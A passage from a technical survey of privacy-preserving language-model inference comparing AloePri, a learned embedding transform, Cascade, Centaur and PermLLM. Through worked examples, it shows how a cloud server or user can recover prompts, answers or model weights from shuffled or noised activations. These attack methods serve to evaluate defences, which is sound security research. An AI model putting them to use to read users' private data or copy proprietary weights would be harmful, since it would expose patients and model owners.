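The bound follows from averaging. The total noise across the d directions, measured by its effect on the predictions, is at most 2K, so at least one direction gets no more than 2K/d. This limit shrinks as the number of coordinates in the model grows. But the direction with the least noise may not separate any two real texts, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 settings failed.

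Bell's result may seem to contradict the success of σ = 0.01, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Thomas and colleagues | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Shuffled | In their original order |
| Noise | On the embedding of every token | On one hidden state inside the model |
| Attacker's task | Rebuild up to 50 tokens, one at a time | Pick one text from a bank of 50,000 |
| Models | Gemma-2-2B | Five, including GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B |
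| Useful | LiveBench score unchanged | Same next token at least half the time |
| Private | ROUGE-L close to 0 | Right text found at most half the time |

The shuffle is the most important difference. Without shuffling, Thomas and colleagues' results agree with Bell's. At σ = 0.01 the model was useful but the prompt was readable, and at σ = 0.1 the prompt was still readable and the model no longer worked. The thresholds matter less, since Bell relaxed one of them considerably and still found almost nothing.

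The attackers' tasks also differ in difficulty. Bell's attacker makes one choice from a list that contains the right answer. The vocabulary-matching attacker builds on its own earlier guesses, so one wrong token early in the prompt can spoil every later comparison. A score of 0.07 may therefore partly reflect early mistakes rather than a lack of information in the hidden states. An attacker that tracked several candidate texts at once might do better, but Thomas and colleagues leave such extensions to future work.

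Bell also trained a network to reconstruct 32-token texts from the hidden states of all their tokens in GPT-2 Small. Without noise, the network recovered 94% of the texts exactly. With equal noise in every direction, it recovered 23% exactly and 95% of the individual tokens. With one kind of noise, weaker in the coordinates that matter most to the predictions, it recovered no texts exactly and 1% of the tokens. That noise also defeated the attackers who chose from a list, but it disturbed the model too much to count as useful.

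The only way Bell found to reach the empty region was to train a new kind of model that predicts from a small part of each hidden state. In versions with about 90 million weights, this raised perplexity from about 69 to between 330 and 440.

### AloePri: a secret vocabulary and matching weights

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AloePri, which was designed at ByteDance and Nanjing University. AloePri combines noise with a secret code for the tokens and changes the model's weights to match. Its two parties are the user, who holds all the secrets, and the server.

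1. Before the service starts, the hospital draws a secret renumbering of the vocabulary. It reorders the embedding table and the output matrix accordingly.
2. It disguises the weights of every part of the model with Gaussian noise and invertible matrices, then uploads the result to the server.
3. For each prompt, it replaces the token numbers with their secret numbers and sends them. The server generates the whole answer in the same code, and the hospital decodes it.

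Suppose the ordinary numbers of "no", "chest", "pain" and "fever" are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their secret numbers are 3, 1, 4 and 2. For "no chest pain", the hospital sends 3, 1, 4. The server looks up those rows in its table, where the hospital has placed the disguised vectors for "no", "chest" and "pain". The server can feed its output back into the model without decoding it, so AloePri doesn't have to wait for the user after every token, as STIP does. AloePri also works with standard inference software.

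Lin and colleagues call the general method covariant obfuscation. Let f(x, θ) be the model's output for a prompt x and weights θ. The method needs a disguise for each of the three, φX for the prompt, φΘ for the weights and φY for the output, as well as a way to reverse φY and a function f̃ that computes on disguised data. These have to satisfy

E[d(f̃(φX(x), φΘ(θ)), φY(f(x, θ)))] ≤ e,

where d is a distance and e a small allowed error. In words, disguising everything and then computing must give nearly the same result as computing first and then disguising the output.

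For example, if the user doubles an input and halves the weight that multiplies it, the product stays the same. STIP's permutations satisfy the condition exactly, apart from rounding error. AloePri adds noise, which causes some error but makes the secret numbering harder to find. Lin and colleagues also prove rules for combining disguises in sequence, in parallel and in sums, so they can design a disguise for each part of the model separately.

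AloePri changes the weights along with the prompt, which cancels much of the disturbance the disguise would otherwise cause. Lin and colleagues report that several earlier methods, which disguise only the data, lost more than 30% accuracy while attackers still recovered over half the tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion weights, AloePri lost 0% to 3.5% accuracy and ran about as fast as the unprotected model.

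The server sees the coded prompt and answer, the disguised weights and all the hidden states. Lin and colleagues consider three kinds of attack, in which the server looks for structural weaknesses in the disguise, trains a network to reconstruct the text, or counts how often each secret number occurs. The attacks they tested on the DeepSeek model recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Lin and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how much information the disguise leaks.

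This is broader testing than most shuffling schemes have had, but the code remains a fixed substitution. If the server learns the text of one prompt, for instance because the hospital pasted in a public guideline, it learns the secret number of every token in that text. It can then read those tokens in all prompts and answers that use the same key. The hospital could change keys to limit the damage, but it would have to prepare and upload the whole model again.

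AloePri is also unsuitable for the firm in the example because the preparation requires the original weights, so the firm would have to give its fine-tuned model to every hospital. At one byte per weight, the DeepSeek model is 671 GB, and the server needs a separate copy for each hospital's key. If the firm prepared the model instead, it would know the code and could read any traffic the cloud company passed on, as in STIP. AloePri suits a user who wants to run an open-weight model or its own model on someone else's hardware.

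### A learned transform that failed its own authors' attack

Instead of choosing a disguise by hand, a designer can train a network to find one. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, did this in October 2026 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The user looks up the embeddings E and passes them through a small network with 55.6 million weights, which adds a displacement Δ. The server receives

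Z = E + Δ

and runs the unchanged model on it. Training rewarded the network for moving each vector away from its original direction while preserving the model's predictions. Since Δ depends on the whole prompt, the same token gets different displacements in different sentences. The server can read the answer, so the method can hide only the prompt.

Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.3% to 80.7% on 1,490 multiple-choice questions. The model missed 68 questions it had previously answered correctly and corrected 45 earlier errors. Most of the new errors came on questions where the model had been almost undecided.

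Roopa and Roopa first measured privacy by looking up the nearest entry in the public embedding table for each transformed vector and counting how often it was the wrong token. The lookup was wrong for 30% of the tokens in these questions and 60% of those in a set of 96 short prompts.

They then tested an attacker who can run such a transform on text it chooses. This attacker knows E and sees Z, so it can compute Δ as the difference between them. The network's design confines Δ to at most 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions. The attacker finds the 64 directions in which Δ varies most, removes them from the intercepted vectors and looks up the nearest entries again. This recovered all 2,794 tokens in the same 96 prompts.

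In the earlier toy vocabulary, "no" is (1, 0, 4) and "pain" is (3, 1, 6). Suppose the transform changes only the third coordinate and sends "pain" as (3, 1, 3). The nearest entry is now "no", so the token counts as hidden under the simple test. An attacker who has noticed that the third coordinate is unreliable ignores it and recognises "pain" from (3, 1).

Keeping the transform secret didn't protect the tokens. Roopa and Roopa trained several versions, and directions learned from one version recovered every token protected by another in all 42 pairs they tried. Training took 20,000 examples on a single H200 graphics processor, so a cloud company that knew the recipe could easily make its own version. Roopa and Roopa did not test an attacker who only observes ordinary traffic. Their data and code are internal, so outsiders can't yet repeat the experiment.

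The simple test measured only how badly one decoder failed, which doesn't show that the embeddings are private. Roopa and Roopa point out that rotating all the embeddings in the same way would defeat that decoder completely while preserving every distance between them. Similarly, Bell's noise on Mistral-7B looked effective only until the attacker took account of how the defence worked. A useful test therefore has to assume that the attacker knows the design, can create its own examples and uses them to adapt the attack.

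A secret key might help. Roopa and Roopa cite OSNIP, a similar system whose transform depends on a key held by the user. In its published tests, an adaptive attacker always succeeded against a version without a key or when it had the right key, and never succeeded with the wrong key. The protection therefore depends on keeping the key from the server, which is difficult if many users share it.

### Cascade: different tokens for different servers

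Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) proposed *Cascade* after breaking the shuffling schemes. It uses no secret key and leaves the values unchanged, but splits them among servers so that none receives them all. Different machines can handle different tokens because most steps in a Transformer treat each token separately, and only attention has to combine them.

1. Each of several compute nodes receives the embeddings of some of the tokens. It calculates the queries, keys and values for those tokens.
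2. For every pair of compute nodes, an attention node receives the queries from one and the keys and values from the other. It calculates the attention between those two groups of tokens.
3. Each compute node collects the partial results for its tokens and averages them. The weights come from the sums of the exponentials in each part's softmax. If these sums are 3 and 1 on the same scale, it takes three quarters of the first result and one quarter of the second.
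4. The compute nodes run the feed-forward block on their own tokens and continue with the next layer.

The result is the same as in ordinary inference. Suppose three compute nodes share a ten-token prompt in groups of two. The first gets tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8, the second gets 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the third gets 5 and 6. The embedding table is public, so each node can read its own tokens. The hidden state of token 7 also depends on tokens 3 to 6, and the first node could try to recover these by vocabulary matching. But it has no hidden states for them, so it can't check them one at a time and has to guess all four together.

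Thomas and colleagues estimate that crossing this gap takes V⁵ trials, or about 10²⁷ with Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. This counts token 7 as unknown, but the node can read it from its embedding, so the maximum is V⁴, about 4 × 10²¹. An attacker can also try likely phrases first. In the original attack, this reduced the search to about 100 trials per token. If the same held for whole phrases, four missing tokens would take about 100 million trials, which a cloud company could manage. The gaps therefore need to be much longer than the formula suggests.

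Thomas and colleagues recommend longer gaps for another reason: a language model can often fill in missing words from the context. They trained a network to reconstruct prompts from what one compute node sees after the first layer. When prompts were split among four nodes one token at a time, the network reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.70. With eight nodes and groups of eight tokens, which leave gaps of 56 tokens, the score fell to 0.22.

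Even at that setting, every node can read an eighth of the note in runs of eight tokens. One run could contain a patient's full name or a diagnosis, and an average score doesn't reflect the harm from such a leak.

The attention nodes receive more information than the compute nodes because their data comes from two groups. In the first layer, the queries and keys are simple functions of the embeddings, so they reveal the tokens too. Thomas and colleagues therefore divide each group further before sending it to the attention nodes. Splitting each group into four lowered the reconstruction score to 0.24, close to a compute node's score.

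The argument assumes that the nodes don't pool their views. In the ten-token example, the first two nodes together are missing only tokens 5 and 6, and all three together have the complete prompt. As with PUMA, the nodes therefore need independent operators. Full separation would take many operators, because eight compute nodes with groups split into four require 32 × 32 = 1,024 attention nodes.

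Cascade is faster than secret sharing. For a 128-token prompt on BERT-base, Cascade with eight compute nodes took 0.74 seconds and exchanged 0.08 GB. PUMA, which uses secret sharing, took 34 seconds and exchanged 10.8 GB, and an unprotected model took 0.09 seconds. But Cascade's design has 8 compute nodes and 64 attention nodes, or more with further splitting, and the test used only 18 machines. Some machines must have done the work of several nodes, and sharing machines this way in a real service would weaken its privacy.

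For Llama-2-7B, Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade took 12.7 seconds with only two compute nodes, too few for good protection. Sigma took 23 seconds plus preparation time for a prompt of the same length, and kept both the prompt and the weights secret under its non-collusion assumption. The comparison is rough because Cascade's machines communicated over a wide-area network and Sigma's over a much faster local one. Still, Cascade's advantage over the best secret-sharing systems is probably much smaller than its advantage over PUMA.

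Cascade also does not protect the weights. Every compute node runs all the layers on its own tokens, so it needs the plain weights for everything except the attention step itself. The hospital could use Cascade with an open-weight model, but the firm would have to give its fine-tuned weights to every company that runs a compute node.

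## Centaur: secret-shared prompts and shuffled weights

Centaur combines secret sharing with shuffling to hide the prompt and the weights. The user splits the prompt into two shares, one for the provider and one for the server, and both compute on their shares with shuffled weights. When a step would be slow to compute on shares, the server reconstructs the values in shuffled order and computes on them directly. In tests, this made Centaur 5 to 30 times faster than three systems based on secret sharing. The provider learns nothing about the prompt except its length. But if the software follows the published algorithms, the server receives enough information to read both the prompt and the answer.

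### Two leaks in STIP

*CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to close two leaks in STIP: the provider gives every user the embedding table, which is part of the secret model, and the server sees the true attention scores.

To show how much unshuffled intermediate results reveal, Luo and colleagues reconstructed texts from them. In one example, they recovered a whole sentence listing London's World Heritage Sites, except for the capital letters. One attack recovered all the test texts perfectly from the attention scores in the first layer of BERT-large.

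### Linear layers without messages

The provider draws a permutation π for the coordinates of the hidden states and another, πf, for the inner coordinates of the feed-forward block. It sends π to the user and the following weights to the server, where We is the embedding table:

W′e = Weπ, W′q = πᵀWq, W′k = πᵀWk, W′v = πᵀWv,

W′o = Woπ, W′1 = πᵀW1πf, W′2 = πfᵀW2π.

It also shuffles γ and β with π. The user, who never receives the embedding table, represents each token as a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, then splits the list into two shares.

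In the toy vocabulary from earlier, π again turns (a, b, c) into (c, a, b), so the rows of W′e are (4, 1, 0) for "no", (1, 2, 6) for "chest", (6, 3, 1) for "pain" and (2, 0, 7) for "fever". The list for "chest" is (0, 1, 0, 0). If we keep only the last two digits of every sum, the hospital could split this list into (63, 39, 85, 20) for the provider and (37, 62, 15, 80) for the server.

Each party multiplies its share by W′e. The provider gets (41, 96, 59) and the server gets (60, 6, 47). These are shares of (1, 2, 6), the shuffled embedding of "chest". The two parties have not exchanged any messages.

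The other linear layers work in the same way. If A and B are shares of xπ, then

AW′q + BW′q = xππᵀWq = xWq = Q.

Each party now has a share of the true queries, but neither can read the queries themselves. This also removes STIP's difficulty with LLaMA's position rotations, because a rotation only multiplies the queries and keys by public numbers, which each party can do to its own share.

### One nonlinear step

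The server computes LayerNorm, GeLU and softmax on shuffled values. For "chest", normalisation takes four steps:

1. The provider sends its share, (41, 96, 59), to the server.
2. The server adds its own share and gets (1, 2, 6).
3. It subtracts the mean, 3, and divides by the spread, about 2.16, which gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). It then applies the shuffled γ and β.
4. It splits the result into two new random shares and sends one to the provider.

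Centaur therefore computes these functions exactly, without PUMA's approximations, and with only one message in each direction.

Luo and colleagues write that LLaMA's SwiGLU works the same way, but their formula, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), leaves out the second vector that SwiGLU multiplies by. The method still works if the provider shuffles both vectors with πf.

### Shuffling the attention scores

To compute the attention scores, the parties multiply shares of Q by shares of K, which requires Beaver triples. The user generates the triples, so there is no outside dealer who could help the provider read the prompt.

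The result is shares of the true scores S, in the original order. If the server reconstructed S for the softmax, it would learn exactly what Centaur is supposed to hide. The parties therefore shuffle the columns first:

1. The user draws a random permutation πt of the token positions, splits it into shares and sends one to each party.
2. The parties multiply their shares of S by their shares of πt, again with Beaver triples, and get shares of Sπt.
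3. The provider sends its share to the server, which reconstructs Sπt, applies softmax to each row and shares the result again.
4. The parties reorder the rows of V to match. The product softmax(S)πtπtᵀV equals softmax(S)V, so the shuffle cancels.

The provider draws this permutation in the paper's overview, but the user draws it in the paper's algorithm. Who draws it makes little difference to privacy as long as the server doesn't learn the permutation.

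In chatbots, however, the causal mask reveals πt to the server. The paper's formula adds the mask to the scores before the shuffle, so the masked entries move along with the columns. With made-up scores for "no chest pain" and the same reordering as before, the server would see this:

| Token | True scores | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| no | 5, −∞, −∞ | −∞, 5, −∞ |
| chest | 2, 7, −∞ | −∞, 2, 7 |
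| pain | 4, 1, 6 | 6, 4, 1 |

As with a shuffled mask in STIP, the server can put the columns back in order by counting the scores in each one. The column for "no" has three scores, the one for "chest" has two and the one for "pain" has one. The server can then read the true scores. The protection may still help with models like BERT, which have no causal mask, but it doesn't stop the second leak in language models that generate text.

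### What each party sees

| Party | Keys | Parts of the model | Data during inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | π, πf | All original weights | Random-looking shares of the prompt, hidden states and answer |
| Server | None | Shuffled weights, including the embedding table | The other shares, plus the shuffled inputs and outputs of every nonlinear function |
| User | π, πt | None | Its own prompt, the Beaver triples and the full output |

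Thomas and colleagues describe two of these points differently, writing that the model developer (the provider) reconstructs the shuffled values and that only the user has the embedding table. Centaur's algorithms contradict both statements. For softmax, GeLU and LayerNorm, the provider sends its share to the server, which reconstructs the values. For the embedding lookup, both parties multiply their shares by the shuffled table, and the paper's list of weights sent to the server includes that table. The confusion about the first point may come from the numbering, because P1 is the provider in STIP and the server in Centaur.

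The provider's view meets the simulation standard because everything it receives during inference looks random, but the server's view does not because it contains shuffled hidden states. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling gives no theoretical guarantee and rely on attack experiments instead.

### The server can look up the prompt

The server can recover the prompt much more easily than Thomas and colleagues assumed, because it holds the shuffled embedding table. In the example above, the server reconstructs (1, 2, 6) during the first normalisation and finds the same vector in the second row of W′e. The shuffle moves the table's columns but leaves its rows in the usual order, so the second row is token number 2. The tokenizer, which every user needs, shows that this token is "chest". The server can read the whole prompt this way without guessing tokens, finding π or colluding with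 anyone.

In LLaMA, the first normalisation receives the bare embeddings, so the lookup works directly. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each embedding, a step that Centaur's lookup algorithm omits. A server without these vectors could work them out from one prompt whose text it knew, by subtracting the table's rows from the values it saw.

The server can also learn the answer. It sees the output of the last normalisation and holds the output matrix, so it can calculate the logits.

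The weights are hardly better protected. All the shuffles cancel inside the model, so the server can take rows from its table, run the shuffled layers and get the same logits as the original model. This gives it a working copy from the start, whereas STIP's server first has to obtain π, πc and the embedding table. For BERT and GPT-2, the copy lacks some small bias vectors in the attention layers, which the provider secret-shares. LLaMA doesn't have these vectors.

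These conclusions follow from the published algorithms, and the software that Luo and colleagues tested may work differently. A provider could also keep the embedding table secret-shared, as in PUMA. This would stop the direct lookup, but the server would still see the shuffled embeddings of every prompt, leaving it in a similar position to STIP's server. On BERT-large, PUMA's embedding step took 4.6 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for Centaur's.

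### Reconstruction tests on BERT-large and GPT-2-large

Luo and colleagues ran three attacks on the values in the first layer, where they expected the most leakage. SIP trains a network on news articles to turn intermediate values back into text. EIA and BRE start with an invented input and adjust it until the model produces the values the attacker observed. EIA adjusts a mixture of tokens, while BRE adjusts the embeddings directly.

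The attackers targeted the attention scores, the attention output, and the values before and after the second half of the feed-forward block. The table shows average ROUGE-L scores in percent. The scores for attacks on random numbers are what an attacker would get by chance.

| Attack | BERT-large, original | BERT-large, shuffled | BERT-large, random | GPT-2-large, original | GPT-2-large, shuffled | GPT-2-large, random |
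|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | 84.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 87.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| EIA | 59.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 91.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| BRE | 38.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 75.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A few scores were higher than the averages. SIP, for example, scored 12.9% from GPT-2-large's shuffled attention output, compared with 2.7% from random numbers. Two other datasets gave similar averages.

Luo and colleagues also tried to find the permutation itself, but the coordinates' distributions were too similar to tell apart. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best guesses, reached at most 14.5%, even when the attackers knew which hidden states belonged to the five most common tokens. It reached 28.4% when guided by the true ROUGE-L score, which no real attacker would have.

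### Why these attacks failed

SIP, EIA and BRE failed, even with full access to the original model, because they were designed for coordinates in their original order. Centaur's real server has the shuffled model, whose outputs are in the same order as the values it would try to decode.

This matters most for EIA, which searches for an input that produces values as close as possible to the observed ones. If both sets of values are in the same shuffled order, the distance between them is the same as without shuffling. An attacker who ran EIA with the server's own weights should therefore score about as well as on unprotected values, provided the missing bias vectors make little difference. For GPT-2-large, that would be around 91% instead of 6.4%.

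Unlike the searches for the permutation, vocabulary matching doesn't require finding it. Centaur's server doesn't even have to sort the values if it runs the shuffled model.

Luo and colleagues argue that context acts like noise, because the same token has different hidden states in different sentences. But the vocabulary-matching attacker knows the context, because it has already recovered all the earlier tokens.

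Thomas and colleagues therefore argue that their attack works on Centaur, though they have not tested it there. The attack needs a causal mask, so it would apply to GPT-2 and LLaMA but not to BERT. The table lookup would work on all three.

### Speed and accuracy

Luo and colleagues compared Centaur with PUMA, MPCFormer and their own earlier system, SecFormer, which simplifies softmax. They used three machines, each with one A100 graphics processor. The local network had a bandwidth of 3 gigabits per second and a round-trip delay of 0.8 milliseconds. They simulated a slower network with a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second and a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds. Times are in seconds.

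| System | BERT-large, local | GPT-2-large, local | BERT-large, slow | GPT-2-large, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 238 | 487 | 4,624 | 8,114 |
| MPCFormer | 50 | 90 | 961 | 1,655 |
| SecFormer | 70 | 122 | 1,161 | 1,923 |
| Centaur | 9.8 | 18.1 | 152 | 286 |

Centaur's published speedups range from 5.0 times over MPCFormer on GPT-2-large to 30.4 times over PUMA on BERT-large. Most of the gain comes from the nonlinear functions. On BERT-large over the local network, softmax took 171 seconds with PUMA and 1.9 with Centaur, while the time for the linear layers only fell from 11.8 to 6.4 seconds. Traffic for the whole run fell from 232 GB to 6.4 GB.

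Centaur matched the accuracy of the unprotected models in every test. BERT-large averaged 82.1 on five language tasks with Centaur and with PUMA, but only 56.1 with MPCFormer, even after retraining. GPT-2-large's average perplexity stayed at 15.2 with Centaur but rose to 248.5 with MPCFormer.

Centaur took 3.0 seconds and 0.39 GB of communication to produce one token from an eight-token prompt with LLaMA-7B. PUMA, which ran without graphics processors, took 200 seconds and 1.8 GB. Luo and colleagues did not compare Centaur with Sigma, which uses graphics processors.

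Centaur also lacks a KV cache, so it must reprocess the whole text for every new token. With 16 tokens of input, generating one token took 6.8 seconds. Even if later tokens took no longer, a 200-token summary would take about 23 minutes, whereas STIP would take about 6 seconds over a wired connection.

### Collusion and the provider's work during inference

If the provider and the server collude, they can add their two shares of the prompt and read it immediately. They can do the same with the answer and every hidden state. Centaur assumes that they don't collude.

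Centaur also assumes that the server and the user don't collude to obtain the weights. If the user gives the server π, the server can restore the original embedding table and all the attention matrices exactly. Only the order of the inner coordinates in the feed-forward block stays unknown, which doesn't affect what the model computes. As with STIP, the server could also get π by opening an account or, if the provider kept the embeddings of an open-weight model, by comparing W′e with the public table.

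The provider and a user gain nothing by colluding, because the server has no secret of its own. They can't read another user's prompt either, since they have only one of its two shares.

The provider has to stay online after delivering the weights, unlike in STIP and PUMA. For every query, it has to multiply its shares by all the weight matrices, which takes as many multiplications as running the model normally. It also has to send a share to the server at every nonlinear step and wait for a new one. LLaMA-7B has four such steps in each of its 32 layers, so over a connection with an 80-millisecond delay, the waiting alone would add about 10 seconds per token.

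This is a poor fit for the firm in the example, which rents a cloud because it can't afford to serve the model itself. The firm would need nearly as much computing power as before to run its half of the protocol. If it ran that half on the same cloud, the cloud company would have both shares of every prompt. The firm would therefore have to rent machines from a second company, and the hospital would depend on the two cloud companies not colluding.

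## PermLLM: shuffled activations go to the user, and the weights are at risk

In PermLLM, the user and the provider run the model together. As in Centaur, they compute the linear layers on secret shares, and one party evaluates the nonlinear functions on shuffled activations, the model's intermediate values. PermLLM gives this job to the user, whereas Centaur gives it to the server. The user already knows the prompt, so the risk is that the shuffled activations reveal the provider's weights. In 2026, researchers recovered the weights of two small models from activations shuffled in this way, although PermLLM hides some values that their main attack used.

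*PermLLM* adds a helper that, like the dealer in MPCFormer, prepares random numbers in advance and takes no part once the prompt arrives. There is no separate model server. The provider's machine holds the weights in readable form, so if the firm in the example rents that machine, the cloud company can copy them. The design therefore suits a provider that runs its own hardware. The hospital's notes stay hidden even if the two companies combine what they see, because together they hold only one of the two shares.

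### Linear layers with fixed weights

The weights are the same for every prompt, so the firm masks them only once. For a weight w and an activation x, the steps are as follows:

1. During setup, the helper sends the firm a random number u, and the firm sends w − u to the hospital.
2. Before each token, the helper draws a random v, calculates c = uv and splits v and c into shares. The firm gets v₀ and c₀, and the hospital gets v₁ and c₁.
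3. When the parties hold shares of x, they combine their shares of x − v.
4. The firm computes w(x − v) + (w − u)v₀ + c₀, and the hospital computes (w − u)v₁ + c₁. The two results add up to wx.

This example again uses w = 7 and x = 12, with u = 93 and v = 58, and keeps only the last two digits of every number. The hospital holds w − u = 14, and the parties reveal x − v = 54. If the firm's shares of v and c are 38 and 79, it gets 7×54 + 14×38 + 79, which ends in 89. The hospital's shares are 20 and 15, so it gets 14×20 + 15, which ends in 95. The two results add up to a number ending in 84, which is 7 × 12.

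The hospital's result doesn't depend on x, so the hospital can do this work before the prompt arrives. But it has to store a masked copy of every weight, which takes 24 GB for a model with six billion weights at four bytes each.

Attention multiplies two secret values, such as queries and keys. PermLLM keeps the masked keys and values of earlier tokens and masks only those of the new token, so the parties don't repeat the earlier work.

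### A nonlinear step on shuffled values

To evaluate a function f such as GeLU, the parties first give the hospital the activations in shuffled order:

1. The firm draws a permutation π and sends it to the helper. The helper draws random vectors r and s, sends both to the hospital, and sends Δ = π(r) − s to the firm.
2. The hospital subtracts r from its share of x and sends the result to the firm.
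3. The firm adds its own share, shuffles the sum with π, adds Δ and sends the result to the hospital.
4. The hospital adds s, which gives π(x), and applies f to it.
5. The parties run the same procedure on f(π(x)) with π reversed, but skip the final message. Each now holds a share of f(x) in the original order.

Suppose x is (2, 5, 1), split into (45, 80, 33) for the firm and (57, 25, 68) for the hospital, and π turns (a, b, c) into (c, a, b). With r = (10, 90, 41) and s = (72, 16, 54), Δ is (69, 94, 36). The hospital sends (47, 35, 27). The firm adds its share to get (92, 15, 60) and shuffles the result to get (60, 92, 15). It then adds Δ and sends (29, 86, 51). The hospital adds s and gets (1, 2, 5), which is x shuffled by π.

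One passage in *PermLLM* has the user draw the permutation π, but in the paper's algorithms the provider draws it. The algorithms must be right, because a user who knew π could undo the shuffle.

For GeLU, π can move a value anywhere in the activation matrix. Softmax and LayerNorm work on one row at a time, so the firm shuffles the values within each row and then shuffles the rows. LayerNorm's learned parameters are public, which saves some computation. They make up less than 0.01% of the model, but they could help the hospital identify the open-weight model the firm started from.

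### Masks that may be too small

The tested version of PermLLM uses decimal numbers, which graphics processors handle fastest, instead of the whole numbers that wrap around in standard secret sharing. It hides each value by adding random noise about 100 times as large, so a masked value still carries a little information about the original. *PermLLM* treats this leak as small and notes that whole numbers would avoid it.

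But the leak could be serious when the model looks up embeddings. As in Centaur, the hospital represents each token as a list, here of about 130,000 entries, all 0 except for a single 1. The root mean square of these entries, which sets the size of the noise, is only 0.0028. If the software applies the rule as printed to this list, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.28, and an entry of 1 stands out. If the noise is drawn from a bell curve, about half the time no more than 20 other entries would be larger than the true one. The firm could then use a language model to pick the most likely of these candidates for every token in the note. Much larger noise in this one step would prevent the attack.

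### Choosing the next token

The logits also go to the hospital in shuffled order. ChatGLM-6B, the model used in the tests, computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state by the embedding table, so if the hospital received the logits in their true order for many prompts, it could work out that table.

The hospital can use any rule to pick a token from the shuffled scores, but it knows only the token's shuffled position. It must find out which token this is without telling the firm its choice. Suppose the firm has shuffled a four-token vocabulary into the order 3, 1, 4, 2, and the hospital picks the second position because it has the highest score. The hospital encrypts the list (0, 1, 0, 0) with homomorphic encryption. The firm multiplies it by (3, 1, 4, 2), adds up the products without decrypting anything, and returns the encrypted total. The hospital decrypts it and gets 1, the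 number of the chosen token. For a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the list fits into about 65 encrypted blocks.

### What the helper learns

The helper knows every mask and permutation. Like MPCFormer's dealer, it receives no shares of the prompt or the weights, so on its own it learns only the model's architecture and the number of tokens in the prompt and answer.

If the dealer colludes with the firm, the two can remove the masks and read the notes, as MPCFormer's dealer and provider can. They don't need to analyse hidden states, because the list that represents each token is masked in the same way. They can also read the answer, because each generated token goes back into the model in the same form.

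If the helper colludes with the hospital, they can unmask the weights the hospital stores and copy the model. The firm masks its weights only once, so a single disclosure of the masks exposes the whole model in its original order. The firm could generate new masks, but the hospital would still have its copy.

Both sides therefore have to trust the helper. If the firm rents its machine from a cloud company, that company can't also be the helper, because it could then read the notes.

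### Three seconds per token

ChatGLM-6B, an open-weight model with about six billion weights, took around 3 seconds per token over a simulated connection with 1 gigabit per second of bandwidth and a round-trip delay of 10 milliseconds. With 100 megabits per second and a delay of 20 milliseconds, it took around 7 seconds per token. The first token takes longer because the parties must process the whole prompt. The prompts had 6 to 62 tokens, and each answer had 20. The output was identical to the unprotected model's.

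At 3 seconds per token, a 200-token summary would take 10 minutes plus the time to read the note. *PermLLM* also compares the time for one large Transformer layer over the faster connection:

| System | Traffic | Rounds of messages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCFormer | 3,074 Mb | 53 | 26.2 s |
| PUMA | about 33 Mb | about 1,500 | 11.5 s |
| PermLLM | 0.49 Mb | 20 | 0.12 s |

MPCFormer's high traffic is partly due to its software, which masks the fixed weights again for every multiplication.

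### Whose secret the shuffled values expose

*PermLLM* points out that only the user, here the hospital, sees the shuffled values, so it could at most recover its own note. The firm sees masked numbers, and vocabulary matching doesn't apply to them.

Thomas and colleagues nevertheless count PermLLM among the schemes they broke. They assume that the user can't run any of the inference and relies on several outside parties, one of which receives the shuffled activations and knows the model's weights. This would be true of PermLLM if the model was open-weight and the hospital handed its half of the protocol to another company, perhaps because it couldn't store the masked weights. The company could then recover the notes from the shuffled activations. The experiments used PermLLM's kind of shuffle, so their high success rates are relevant to that arrangement.

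They don't apply to PermLLM as published, because the user runs its own half. Secret weights would also hinder an outside company. Ritual mentions extending the attack to secret weights for STIP and Centaur, but not for PermLLM. If the firm gave that company the weights, the two wouldn't need the attack, because they could combine their shares of the prompt.

| Arrangement | Who sees shuffled activations | Secret at risk |
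|---|---|---|
| STIP | Server | Prompt, and weights derived from a public model |
| Centaur | Server | Prompt and weights |
| PermLLM | User | Weights |
| PermLLM with the user's half outsourced | Outside company | Prompt, if the company knows the weights |

### Aligning the shuffles and solving for the weights

Anyone who sees enough different inputs to a linear layer, and the matching outputs, can solve for its weight matrix W. PermLLM defends against this by using a different permutation each time, so the first number in one vector and the first number in the next belong to different coordinates.

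Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a way around this in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. If two activation vectors are nearly identical before shuffling, the attacker can match each number in one shuffled vector to the closest number in the other. This puts both vectors in the same order, although the attacker doesn't know that order. The paper uses an algorithm that minimises the total squared difference, but sorting both vectors and pairing the values by rank gives the same minimum.

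Suppose the rows of W are (1, 3) and (2, 0). The input (1, 2) gives the output (5, 3), and the slightly different input (1.1, 2) gives (5.1, 3.3). The hospital sees the following:

| | Input seen | Output seen | Input aligned | Output aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 5 | 2, 1 | 3, 5 |
| Query 2 | 1.1, 2 | 5.1, 3.3 | 2, 1.1 | 3.3, 5.1 |

In the aligned vectors, raising the second input by 0.1 raises the outputs by 0.3 and 0.1, so the second row of the recovered matrix is (3, 1). The output of query 1 then gives the first row, (0, 2). These are the original weights with the rows and the columns swapped.

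With real layers, the attacker collects the aligned inputs in a matrix Xπ and the aligned outputs in Yπ′, then solves for

W′ = (Xπ)⁻¹Yπ′ = πᵀWπ′.

This has the same form as STIP's shuffled weights, so the copy computes the same function as the original if the output order of each recovered matrix matches the input order of the next. Li and colleagues prove this for a simple chain of layers. A Transformer also adds each block's input to its output, so both must be in the same order. The attacker could probably find that order by solving another set of linear equations, but the proof leaves this step out.

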